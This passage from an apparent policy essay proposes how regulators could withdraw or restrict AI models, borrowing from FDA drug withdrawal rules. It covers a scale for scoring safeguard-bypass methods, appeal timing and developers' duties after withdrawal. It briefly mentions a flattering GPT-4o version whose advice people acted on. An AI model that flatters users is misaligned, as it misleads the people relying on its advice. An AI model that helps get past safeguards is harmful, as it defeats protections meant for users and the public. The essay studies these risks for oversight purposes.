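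Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four questions: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first question. The scale could help a regulator decide when to act, although companies subject to the rules should not have the final say over them.

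FDORA's four grounds for withdrawal would transfer to AI with few changes, with misleading claims about a model's safety replacing false promotion. If the harm is slow, the developer could appeal before an order to withdraw or restrict the model took effect, as drug companies do, provided that the appeal had a deadline. If the harm is fast or irreversible, the order should take effect first. The regulator would then have to give the developer written reasons within days and a hearing before an independent panel within a few weeks.

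### Harm that remains after removal

Nearly 1,000 patients had received Elevidys by the time of the dispute, and they still carry the gene therapy whatever the FDA decides about future sales. Similarly, restoring the old GPT-4o did not reverse any decisions people had made on the flattering version's advice.

A developer's duties should continue after it withdraws a model. Doctors can still monitor the livers of patients who received Elevidys, and a developer can similarly warn people who may have acted on a model's bad advice. The developer should also store the withdrawn model securely, because investigators may need to reproduce what it did.

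The developer needs records to find the people affected. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and says this policy has reduced customers' goodwill. Thirty days may be enough to trace a cyberattack that someone notices quickly, but it would be far too short for harm that takes a year to appear. Keeping everyone's conversations for years would create a serious privacy risk. For slow harms, a developer could instead keep long-term records only for people who agree to join a study.
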